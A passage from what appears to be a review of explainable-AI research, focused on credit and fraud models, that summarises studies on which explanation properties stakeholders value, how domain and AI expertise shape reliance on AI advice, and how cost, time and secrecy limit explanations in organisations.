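All three classifications also describe needs as if people had them before anyone discussed the model. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) found that people in industry negotiate what interpretability means as a project moves from planning to deployment. For example, a validator may ask for a complete account of the model, then settle for tests on the riskiest groups of applicants after learning what the data scientist can produce.

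### Which properties people say they want

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate how important twelve properties of explanations were for different uses, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The participants were 35 experts on explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers, and 32 online workers who owned financial assets. Each expert considered one of five applications, including loan evaluation, and all the online workers considered an investment adviser. The table shows average ratings for eight of the properties and four of the six uses. Only experts rated model improvement, and the other columns combine both groups' ratings.

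| Property | Improving a model | Judging what a model can do | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Openness about the explanation's own limits | 4.06 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Showing the model's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 4.06 | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.94 | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
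| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Actionability | 3.48 | 3.78 | 3.97 | 3.34 |
| Brevity | 3.42 | 3.58 | 3.09 | 2.84 |

Faithfulness had the highest rating overall. The rating for completeness varied most with the use. It ranked third of the twelve properties for auditing but tenth for supporting a decision. This fits the different needs of a validator, who has to vouch for the whole model, and an officer, who has to decide about one applicant.

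Participants also gave high ratings to two properties that most explanation methods lack: showing how uncertain the model is and stating where the explanation stops being valid. A loan officer who gets a SHAP chart usually gets neither. Explanation cards would provide the second, because they state where a piece of advice holds.

Brevity ranked last of the twelve properties for supporting a decision, although ease of understanding ranked fourth. People apparently wanted explanations they could follow, even if these were not especially short. The case for giving managers brief explanations rests on the experts, who rated brevity 4.00 for judging what a model can do, while the online workers rated it only 3.12.

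The two groups also disagreed about follow-up questions and tailoring. For supporting a decision, experts gave their highest rating, 4.29, to being able to ask follow-up questions, which the online workers rated 3.81. The online workers cared more about explanations tailored to their own needs. For judging what a model can do, they rated tailoring 4.28, the joint highest in that column, compared with 3.63 from the experts. Liao and colleagues suggest that users may prefer a system to work out what they need without being asked.

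The ratings did not differ significantly between lending, medicine and the other applications, but with about seven experts per application, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It is weak evidence for what applicants need, because it left out contesting a decision and nobody answered as a refused applicant. Its main weakness is that it recorded only opinions. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, overreliance was worst with the GPT-4 assistant that answered typed questions, a format close to what the experts wanted.

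### Whether those properties help

Nofshin and colleagues measured how well people performed tasks with different explanations. They built artificial models and calculated several feature attributions for each one. All the attributions were as faithful as possible, but some also had to be short, some stable, and some both. Very small decision trees, acting as simulated users, then learned to do three tasks with these attributions. The researchers used the results to predict which explanations would help real people, and a user study supported their predictions.

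Faithful explanations worked best for finding out whether a model had used a forbidden input, such as gender, and for predicting its output. These tasks resemble a validator's work, so the result supports the high rating for faithfulness in auditing. For "what if" questions, such as whether the score would rise if the applicant owed less, stability mattered more. Nofshin and colleagues measured instability as the largest value of

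‖w − w′‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all cases x′ within a set distance of the applicant x, where w and w′ are the attributions for the two cases. A large value means that the explanation changes a lot when the application changes a little.

A stable attribution can be more useful to an applicant than a faithful one. In an invented example, a model's score generally falls as debt rises, but a quirk in the training data makes the score rise slightly when debt is between 44% and 46% of income. For an applicant at 45%, the most faithful attribution matches the model's behaviour close to that point, so it shows more debt as an advantage. A stable attribution has to be almost the same for applicants at 40% and 50%, so it doesn't reflect the quirk and shows debt as a disadvantage. An applicant who plans to cut debt to 30% needs the stable attribution, because a cut that large would raise the score.

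The value of a short explanation depended on how much information the user could handle, both in the simulations and later among real people. Nofshin and colleagues chose models in which the properties conflict, so their results show that the choice can matter but don't show how often it matters for a real credit model.

The top rating for faithfulness also needs qualifying. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, in an artificial task where prior knowledge didn't help. Only some of the differences in correctness changed how well people understood the model. A bank's loan officers might therefore gain little if it replaced a fairly faithful method with a slightly better one. A validator looking for a forbidden input can tolerate less error, because the explanation could be wrong about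 that input.

### A fraud-detection system with three audiences

Banks also use models to stop fraudulent card payments. In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) use a constructed case to work through what explaining such a system would involve. They call the case an empirical validation and describe a system at a European retail bank, but later say it is based on a representative profile rather than a specific deployment. They collected no new data and studied no users.

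The imagined system is a boosted model with 250 trees and 87 inputs. It handles about 4.2 million transactions a day and has 200 milliseconds to score each one and explain the result. About 0.08% of transactions, or 3,360 a day, are fraudulent. At the accuracy Mestre and colleagues assume, the model would catch roughly 2,790 of these and wrongly flag about 1,140 legitimate payments.

Compliance officers and regulators need records that let them reconstruct later why the system blocked a payment. Fraud analysts need to see which inputs raised suspicion so that they can quickly release legitimate payments. Customer service agents need a plain reason to give a cardholder on the phone. Data scientists need explanations that accurately reflect how the model produces its results, so that they can find out why it keeps flagging, say, one type of shop.

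Mestre and colleagues rated five explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, drawing on earlier research and their own judgement, and combined the ratings into a score for each audience. The user score, for example, is

1.10 × (0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability),

with a maximum of 5. The factor of 1.10 raises the importance of users because the system can block payments before anyone has checked them. The overall score gives compliance and users a weight of 0.4 each, and developers 0.2.

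| Method | Compliance | Users | Developers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.70 | 3.82 |
| LIME | 2.76 | 4.40 | 3.50 | 3.56 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| Rules extracted from the model | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 | 3.90 |
| Similar past transactions | 2.30 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.52 |

No method scores highest for everyone, so the paper recommends three. SHAP would run on every transaction and is expected to take under 50 milliseconds. Counterfactuals, which take about 100 milliseconds, would be reserved for blocked payments that a cardholder disputes or an analyst reviews. Once a week, the bank would fit a single decision tree to the model's outputs and give compliance staff the resulting rules.

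The division of labour is sensible, but the scores behind it are fragile. If SHAP scored 2 instead of 3 for comprehensibility, its overall score would fall to 3.56, level with LIME. The compliance score also gives no weight to faithfulness, which Liao's participants considered the most important property for auditing. The weekly rules only approximate the model, so an auditor could approve rules that the system does not exactly follow. Mestre and colleagues acknowledge that using a single user score for both analysts and customer service agents is another weakness.

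### Which conflicts separate explanations can settle

Giving people separate explanations works when they need different parts of the same account, because nobody is worse off when a colleague sees more or less detail. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) proposes a layered explanation that contains enough for everyone, with each recipient opening as much as they need. For a blocked payment, the data scientist could open all 87 attributions, the analyst the five largest, and the customer service agent one sentence based on them.

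The bank would have to store the explanation when it makes the decision. Tomsett and colleagues argue that investigators should see the explanation people received at the time, and LIME may give a different one if the bank runs it again.

Limiting access by role can also protect privacy. The files of similar past borrowers may help a loan officer judge an applicant's score, but showing them to the applicant would expose other customers' finances. Tomsett and colleagues therefore suggest withholding such comparisons from some roles.

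Separate explanations do not help when the bank can't tell the recipients apart. In a sample counterfactual from Mestre and colleagues, a blocked payment would have gone through if the amount had been below £120 and the shop had been in the cardholder's country. An honest cardholder can learn from this why the payment failed, but a thief can use it to avoid further blocks by keeping purchases small and local. On their assumed figures, about seven in ten flagged payments are fraudulent, so if the reason appeared at the checkout, most of the people reading it would be fraudsters. Fewer people would see it if the bank released it only in disputes, but a thief who has taken over an account can open a dispute too. Mestre and colleagues note that fraudsters adapt, but discuss this only as a reason explanations go out of date.

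Lenders face a milder version of this problem. Tomsett and colleagues mention that a lender may fear applicants will game a model they understand well. How much that matters depends on the reason disclosed. SCHUFA can publish the points it gives for the age of a credit card because nobody can backdate one, and an applicant who pays off a debt because of an explanation has probably become a better risk. But if the model relies on the stated purpose of the loan, an applicant can write down a different one, so an explanation that helps people correct honest mistakes also helps others invent an answer. Langer and colleagues raise a similar problem with recruitment tests, where explaining a low score could let candidates game the test and make it worthless. They conclude that some wishes for an explanation may not be justified, depending on the context, the law and ethics.

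Other conflicts concern what a single explanation should tell one person. A manager who wants staff to accept the credit model may want the loan officer to read about its strengths, but the officer needs to know where it goes wrong. Giving the manager a separate report does not settle what the officer should see. Similarly, an applicant refused for three independent reasons needs a letter that covers all three but is short enough to follow, and keeping a complete file in the validator's office does not solve that problem.

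Tomsett and colleagues expect a system's owners to decide how much each role may see. If the bank owns the model, it therefore decides whether its concern about applicants gaming the model outweighs the applicant's interest in a full answer, unless the law or a supervisor removes that choice.

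## How users' expertise changes the effect of an explanation

Domain expertise lets people check a reason against what they know about the case, while AI expertise helps them read the explanation correctly. Suppose a bank shows its loan officers a SHAP chart for a refused application, and the longest bar is for "six months in current job". An officer with twenty years in lending may see from the file that the applicant left a failing shop for a hospital, and conclude that the model has treated a good sign as a bad one. An officer who used to be a data analyst may know less about employers but remember that a SHAP value is an average over many comparisons, so the bar does not show how the score would change after another year in the job.

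Both kinds of expertise can also mislead users. The veteran may dismiss a correct score because it contradicts a hunch, and the former analyst may accept a wrong one because it comes with a familiar chart. A new recruit with neither can check very little, and may assume the model is good because the chart looks technical.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

Much of the research on explanations measures trust, which is a person's confidence in a system. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. More trust helps only if the system is trustworthy, since a loan officer who trusts a bad credit model will make worse decisions than a sceptical colleague. Appropriate reliance, by contrast, concerns how people use the system's advice.

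For a yes-or-no decision, let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let F be the share of those cases in which the person follows it, and O the share of the other cases in which the person overrides it. Overriding a wrong yes-or-no recommendation always gives the right answer, so

accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × O.

Now suppose an explanation is merely persuasive and makes people agree with the AI more often by an amount d, whether it is right or wrong. F rises by d and O falls by d, so accuracy changes by

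a × d − (1 − a) × d = (2a − 1) × d.

If an explanation makes people agree with the AI 10 percentage points more often, whether the AI is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 5 points when the AI is right 75% of the time, even though they catch fewer of its mistakes. Their accuracy falls by 2 points if the AI is right only 40% of the time. Researchers can tell persuasion from better judgement only if the AI in their experiment is sometimes wrong and they report separately how often people follow it when it is right and how often they override it when it is wrong.

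Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies of explainability and trust, and found a correlation of about 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the differences in trust (the square of the correlation). Results varied between studies much more than would be expected by chance. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. A correlation between explainability and trust, however strong, doesn't show whether the extra trust led to better decisions.

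People's sense of how well they understand an AI system is also a poor guide to their actual understanding. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) had 149 people check online comments that an AI had classified as toxic or harmless. LIME highlighted the words that most influenced each classification. Participants then rated how well they understood the system and took a 12-question test on it. Those who felt they understood it trusted it somewhat more (a correlation of 0.20), but test scores were almost uncorrelated with both trust (0.03) and self-rated understanding (0.01).

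### AI expertise

Data scientists can also have such illusions. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 as they worked with SHAP charts and the curves of a generalised additive model. The data scientists often trusted these tools too much or misused them. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, although a bank would ask people like them to explain the charts to everyone else.

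*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI judged robots that explained their actions in different ways. Both groups put unwarranted faith in explanations that consisted only of numbers. People with an AI background associated numbers with sound algorithmic reasoning, while people without one inferred intelligence from numbers they could not interpret. The study examined perceptions, so it does not show whether either group would have followed bad advice.

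In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) measured decisions by asking 283 people to predict whether students at a Portuguese university would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants looked at facts such as grades and debts, made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw how much each fact had counted towards it, shown as coloured highlights in the data, a bar chart or a text.

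The table shows how often people gave up their first choice when the AI disagreed with it. Switching corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right, and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one when the AI was wrong.

| Version and user | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 |
| Text, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 |
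| Bar chart, AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 |
| All versions, no AI experience | 51.0% | 40.2% | 10.8 |
| All versions, AI experience | 47.1% | 32.3% | 14.8 |

These percentages are shares of decisions, not of people. When people without AI experience had the right answer and then read a text in favour of the wrong one, they switched 73.3% of the time. They switched almost as often when the text favoured the wrong answer as when it favoured the right one, so the text persuaded them without helping them judge. People with AI experience resisted wrong advice better when it came as text. Bar charts misled them more often than any other format did, and with these charts they switched to wrong answers slightly more often than to right ones. Spillner and colleagues did not test why, but familiarity with such charts is one possible reason, and Kaur's findings on data scientists make it plausible.

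The evidence is firmer for the overall persuasive effect than for the individual percentages. In a statistical model of all the disagreements, a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 for people without AI experience and by about 1.8 (6.5 × 0.28) for people with it. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the estimates are rough, and the 6.5 could plausibly be anything from 2 to 22. The researchers did not test the split by both experience and whether the AI was right for significance. They also tested highlights and no explanation in an earlier round, using suggestions they had fixed in advance, whereas the texts and bar charts explained a real model. Comparisons between the two rounds therefore mix the effect of the format with the effect of the AI.

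Many participants in Spillner and colleagues' study barely read the explanations. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. In that task the AI agreed with everybody's first choice, and across the study people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. A loan officer who behaves the same way will read the reasons closely when the score is a surprise and skim them when it isn't. If the officer and the model make the same mistake, the officer is therefore least likely to notice it from the explanation.

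Nimmo and colleagues found that experience with AI predicted neither trust nor understanding. Age and openness to new ideas were the only traits linked to understanding, with people 30 years older scoring about 2 points lower out of 15. They therefore question whether it is worth tailoring explanations to fine-grained personal traits. But the study mostly compared beginners with other beginners, so it cannot rule out an effect of real AI expertise. Participants rated their experience between 1 and 6 on a scale that went up to 10, with an average of about 3. Spillner's participants also reported only whether they had experience with AI, which requires much less expertise than building a model.

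### Domain expertise

An explanation could be more useful to people who know little about the subject, because they have the most to learn from it, or to people who know a lot, because they are better able to notice when it makes no sense.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found evidence that explanations help less specialised readers. They gave 222 physicians a series of chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Some were radiologists, who specialise in reading such images, and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine. For some X-rays, the advice included a mark on the image showing where the suspected condition was visible. The marks raised accuracy by 5.66% among the non-radiologists, which was statistically significant, and by 3.41% among the radiologists, which was not.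 With marked images, the non-radiologists did about as well as the radiologists.

The gap between 5.66% and 3.41% is small, and two effects may not differ reliably even when only one is statistically significant. On the hardest X-ray, the marks seemed to help the radiologists a good deal too. More importantly, the suggested diagnosis was always correct, so a physician who followed every suggestion without looking at the image would have got a perfect score. The experiment could therefore detect underreliance but not overreliance.

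In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which people did their usual kind of work with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap of the image areas behind that score. The study measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty cases people caught and the share of healthy ones they passed.

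| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy for both factory workers and radiologists, but in different ways. Factory workers followed correct advice more often and also caught more of the AI's mistakes, which is appropriate reliance. Radiologists also followed correct advice more often, but they overruled wrong advice less often, which looks more like persuasion. Their balanced accuracy still rose because the AI was usually right.

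The figures for overruling the AI rest on very few images. Its results work out at five mistakes in each experiment: three false alarms and two misses (defects in the factory, lesions in the hospital images). The improvement among factory workers was statistically significant, but it might not hold for other kinds of mistake. The drop among radiologists could be due to one or two misleading heatmaps.

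Senoner and colleagues also gave the factory task to inexperienced online workers. Heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, against 7.7 for the factory workers, and their detection of defects by about as much. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on domain expertise, probably because a missing component on a circuit board is easy to see once a heatmap shows people where to look. A shadow on a lung is harder to judge even after somebody has pointed it out. Loan applications are also harder to judge, because nothing in the file shows directly whether the applicant will repay.

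### When experts trust themselves too much

Experts can also make poor use of good advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants who were not tutors to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of talent. All of them first took a short training module. An AI based on GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 items in each version of the task. Some versions showed only the AI's verdict, while others added written reasons, highlighted phrases or both.

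Chen and colleagues defined over-reliance as the share of items people got wrong when the AI was wrong, and under-reliance as the share they got wrong when the AI was right. Over-reliance was 74.4% among non-tutors and 66.0% among tutors, while under-reliance was 13.1% and 19.5% respectively. The results for each version of the study are more informative than these averages, which include a version where participants saw no AI advice and so could not have relied on it.

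| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistakes on items the AI got wrong** | | |
| No AI advice | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict with written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| **Mistakes on items the AI got right** | | |
| No AI advice | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict with written reasons | 15.6% | 11.5% |

People working without help were wrong on about half of the items that were difficult for the AI, so much of the "over-reliance" consists of mistakes they would have made anyway. Seeing the AI's verdict raised this error rate by about 14 points for tutors and 22 for non-tutors. Adding written reasons made tutors agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and the remaining gaps between the groups were not statistically significant. Across both groups, written reasons increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance,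 with no significant effect on overall accuracy. Highlighted phrases changed neither over-reliance nor under-reliance. People took 10 to 13 seconds per item with either kind of explanation, compared with 6 or 7 with the verdict alone.

The tutors' independence did not help them, because they were no better at the task than the AI or the non-tutors. Without AI advice, the tutors got 69.6% of items right and the non-tutors 71.4%, while the AI got 80%. The tutors' professional training seems to have given them more confidence in this task but no more skill. They were also much younger, at 22 on average compared with 39, so the groups differed in more than expertise. A bank likewise cannot be sure whether experience has made its senior loan officers better judges or only more confident. It can compare their past decisions with what borrowers later did, but it never finds out whether the applicants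 they refused would have repaid.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who teamed up with AI systems in a tournament. For some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations before choosing what to submit. Teams working with AI did better than either the people or the AIs alone. They more often ignored a correct suggestion (3.9% of opportunities) than gave up a correct answer for a wrong one (1.7%).

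Part of the problem was the AIs' confidence scores, which were about as good as chance at identifying the right answer when people and AI disagreed. The other main cause was confirmation bias. If one of the two AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team ignored the right answer 64.5% of the time, and highly skilled teams were especially prone to this. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But the features that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations, differed from those that predicted a right answer, such as coherent reasoning. Over successive rounds, the share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18%. The players were competing for points and quickly learned which AI teammates to listen to, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether overriding a score was a mistake.

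### Whether people understand the inputs

Domain expertise also affects whether people understand the inputs that most explanations of credit decisions name. If they don't know what an input means, they can't check a reason based on it. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a refusal that cites low "income" and low "character". An applicant can compare the stated income with a payslip, but "character" is so vague that even a faithful attribution to it wouldn't tell them what the bank had measured.

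Their scale measures this before anyone builds the model. People rate how much they agree with statements about an input, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They rate eight statements for numerical inputs, such as debt, and nine for inputs that fall into categories, such as type of degree. One group of statements covers what the input means and how it is measured ("I know what this feature measures"), and the other covers its link to the decision ("I think that the feature is important for the outcome").

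Rossberg and colleagues drafted the statements from earlier research and revised them after talking to experts and lay people. They then asked 1,440 people to each rate three of nine inputs from lending, medicine and hiring. In half of the sample, they found two groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, and dropped statements that fitted poorly or repeated others. They checked that the same two groups appeared in the other half. A single combined score fitted the answers much worse than two separate scores.

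A bank could give the scale to loan officers and applicants separately. If officers understood "credit utilisation" and applicants did not, the bank could keep the input and explain it in its letters, or replace it with a plainer one. Rossberg and colleagues suggest using the scores in training to penalise the model for using inputs that people find hard to understand.

The scale records what people think they understand, which was almost unrelated to what they did understand in the study by Nimmo and colleagues. Its statements about an input's link to the decision also cover whether using the input is fair. An applicant who knows what a postcode is but objects to its use in lending would give it a low score. The bank should score the two parts of the scale separately, because objections and confusion need different responses. A high score does not mean that someone knows how the model uses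 the input. An officer may know what "time in current job" means and still misread its SHAP value.

### Why the findings differ

Large reviews are less encouraging than the factory study. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Another review found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further. Such averages can combine experiments in which explanations helped with others in which they did harm.

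The experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows how an explanation can raise accuracy without helping people spot mistakes. They asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the asking price in an advertisement was reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of right verdicts that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong verdicts that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be chance. The accuracy formula gives

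without explanations: 0.75 × 69.9% + 0.25 × 40.0% = 62.4%

with explanations: 0.75 × 74.6% + 0.25 × 37.7% = 65.4%.

People improved only because they agreed more often with an AI that was better at the task than they were. They would have scored 75% if they had always followed it.

Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. When the two verdicts agreed, people took this as confirmation. They followed correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). But the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, and both came from the same model. Participants who knew more about cars overrode more of the wrong verdicts, which suggests that domain expertise gave some protection.

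Mishra and colleagues suggest that people could not use the explanations to check the advice because the explanations described the AI's reasoning without adding evidence about the car. A heatmap on a circuit board directs the inspector to evidence they can see, and the trivia explanations that pointed to specific clues similarly directed people to evidence. A SHAP chart directs users to evidence they can check for only some of its inputs. An officer can check whether the applicant started a new job six months ago, but can't tell from the chart whether the model gives that fact the right weight.

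The effect of an explanation also depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. In the car and tutoring experiments, the AI was more accurate than the average participant, so anything that made people agree with it tended to raise their scores. If a bank's officers are more accurate than its model because they know local employers, the same persuasive explanation could make their decisions worse. In the experiments where the advice was always correct, every increase in agreement counted as an improvement. Those results may indicate how quickly physicians absorb good advice, but a bank should not use them to predict whether its officers will catch a bad score.

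The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey of user studies written in 2022, noted that researchers with similar aims measured success in different ways. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung diseases with an AI that presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors gave the highest trust ratings to highlighted text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. They got more than 95% of cases right even when the AI was less reliable, which left little room for any format to improve accuracy. Every version included an explanation, so the experiment could not measure what explanations add.

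## How cost, time, skills and secrecy limit explanation in organisations

The doctors, inspectors and tutors in these experiments received finished explanations. In a bank, someone has to choose the method, pay for the computing, put the results into words a loan officer will read, and decide how much an applicant may see. Any of these steps can stall the work, even if the bank has a good method and willing readers.

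### What finance professionals put first

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance and asked each to rank five considerations in adopting an AI system: accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance with laws and internal rules, cost, and speed. The researchers used the ranking mainly to get people talking and published no tallies, so the findings are the reasons people gave.

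Interviewees put accuracy and compliance first because they saw a system without them as a liability, however explainable it was. A bank executive said a client who got one wrong answer would never use the tool again. For a credit model, accuracy meant few wrong predictions and steady performance over time. For an assistant that answers questions from internal documents, it meant the answer came from those documents. A project manager added that an inaccurate explanation makes matters worse, because the team then has two errors and cannot tell what happened.

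Interviewees described compliance as a precondition for using an AI system. One, who certifies AI systems, said a financial firm would not get approval for a system without explainability, and two others believed that European supervisors do not allow black boxes to be used for decisions at all. This makes the rankings hard to interpret. One person put compliance first because it was a given, and another put it last because the prototype in question already restricted the information it gave out, so neither ranking shows how much compliance the person would trade for anything else.

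How easy a system was to understand determined whether colleagues used it at all. Some interviewees would accept slightly lower accuracy if a system was easier to understand. Accuracy therefore seems to work as a minimum standard, and among models that meet it, a clearer one can be preferable to a slightly more accurate one.

A developer at one bank worked on a credit model for an Asian market. The model used unconventional data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app or used cash machines. The developer showed SHAP plots to the business unit, whose staff could not follow them because they were used to regression coefficients. A coefficient is the same for every applicant, but the SHAP value for app logins can differ between two people who logged in the same number of times.

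The developer therefore sorted the inputs by hand into three groups: those that raised the score as they increased, those that lowered it, and those with a more complicated pattern. Business staff could compare these labels with what they knew about customers. The labels left out a lot, since "complicated" meant only that no simple rule applied. The bank went ahead with the model and expanded its credit card base by 40%.

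Evite and colleagues found their interviewees through their project's network, social media and referrals. Most worked for European institutions, where strict regulation may have shaped their answers, and 15 of the 20 were men. Four worked at the same bank and five for companies that sell AI. The list of employers includes no supervisory authority. People describing their own work may also leave out abandoned projects. One interviewee suggested that a consideration might come last only because of how the interviewer presented the options. The study is good evidence of how these considerations interact, but not of how many banks would rank them the same way.

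### When an explanation is too slow or too expensive

How quickly an explanation is needed depends on who will use it. One of Evite's interviewees, whose team was still developing its system, was happy to wait overnight for results. Staff who use a system in their daily work are much less patient. Financial crime investigators had targets of one to three days per case, and a project manager expected customer service staff to go back to typing their own answers if the model took an hour.

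Exact SHAP values show where the computing time goes. The time for one explanation is roughly

number of sets of inputs × number of reference applicants × time per model run.

With twelve inputs, 100 reference applicants and a model that takes a tenth of a millisecond per prediction, the calculation takes 4,096 × 100 × 0.0001 seconds, or about 41 seconds. A thousand applications would take more than 11 hours. That is acceptable for a validator's overnight report, but 41 seconds is a long wait during a phone call, and each additional input doubles the time. Shortcuts for tree models avoid most of this computation, and sampling reduces it for other models but gives less exact values.

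A developer told Evite and colleagues that counterfactual explanations require a very expensive search if the model is big. One bank with small-scale AI had no major costs from explanations, while a larger user kept count of every request its software sent to a model. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, practitioners who build language software reported that explanation methods needed so much memory and computing power that the delay made some systems hard to use. They considered the usual methods infeasible for the largest language models. Some also struggled with explanation software that nobody maintained any more.

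The staff time spent reading explanations can cost more than the computing needed to produce them. If a loan officer needs five minutes to read an explanation and compare it with the file, 200 applications take nearly 17 hours, or about two working days. A bank that sets its officers' targets without counting those hours in effect gives them no time to read the explanations.

### Who receives the explanations

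If explanations are expensive, an organisation is likely to produce them first for the people who gain most from them, who in 2019 were mainly engineers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2019) reports interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods, and the rest described how their organisations used or studied them. Most explanations went to the engineers who had built the model and wanted to check it before release. Of eight uses the paper lists, five served engineers, three served specialists such as loan officers, and none served the people the model made decisions about.

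Bhatt and colleagues attribute this partly to the explanations, which often contradicted what domain experts believed. Models pick up correlations that have no causal basis, and a faithful explanation reveals them. An engineer can use such a contradiction to find a fault, but a customer just gets a strange reason. Some organisations therefore had an expert check each explanation before users saw it. Explanations were also technically difficult to produce in real time, and many organisations were unclear about what they wanted them for. One research scientist said that senior managers promoted explainability strongly but that it sometimes became a formality.

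Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the news industry in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*. They interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*, about their article recommendation systems. No organisation clearly reported using explainability algorithms, although one interviewee assumed that the engineers used whatever they needed. Three organisations had internal dashboards that helped editors see what the recommender was doing. Engineers often debugged by hand, for example by checking what the system had recommended to a few users.

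Two of the nine organisations ruled out explanations for readers. At one, an interviewee doubted that many readers wanted them or that they would bring in business. The other did not personalise its recommendations, so it saw less need to explain them. An engineer at another organisation recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year. Low demand from news readers is weak evidence about demand from borrowers, because a refused applicant has to find the money elsewhere, whereas a reader can scroll past a dull recommendation.

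The language-technology interviews, held between December 2023 and September 2024, had different results. The researchers counted justifying a model's outputs, often to users or clients, among the aims of 13 of the 15 interviewees. One reported that doctors and patients were afraid to rely on a model that gave no reasons. But having this aim does not mean that users get an explanation that works, and 11 of the 15 considered their current methods insufficient. The researchers had also invited only people with experience in explainability, so the sample excludes teams that never explain anything.

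Bhatt and colleagues' finding therefore still holds in part. At the news organisations, what explanation there is stays mostly in-house and involves fewer formal methods than Bhatt's interviewees used. In finance and language technology, the audience now includes business units, auditors, regulators and clients as well as engineers. None of these studies used a random sample or counted how many explanations each group received, so they cannot show how far the balance between these groups has shifted. They offer the least evidence about explanations for people affected by a decision, such as refused applicants.

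### Translation is somebody's job

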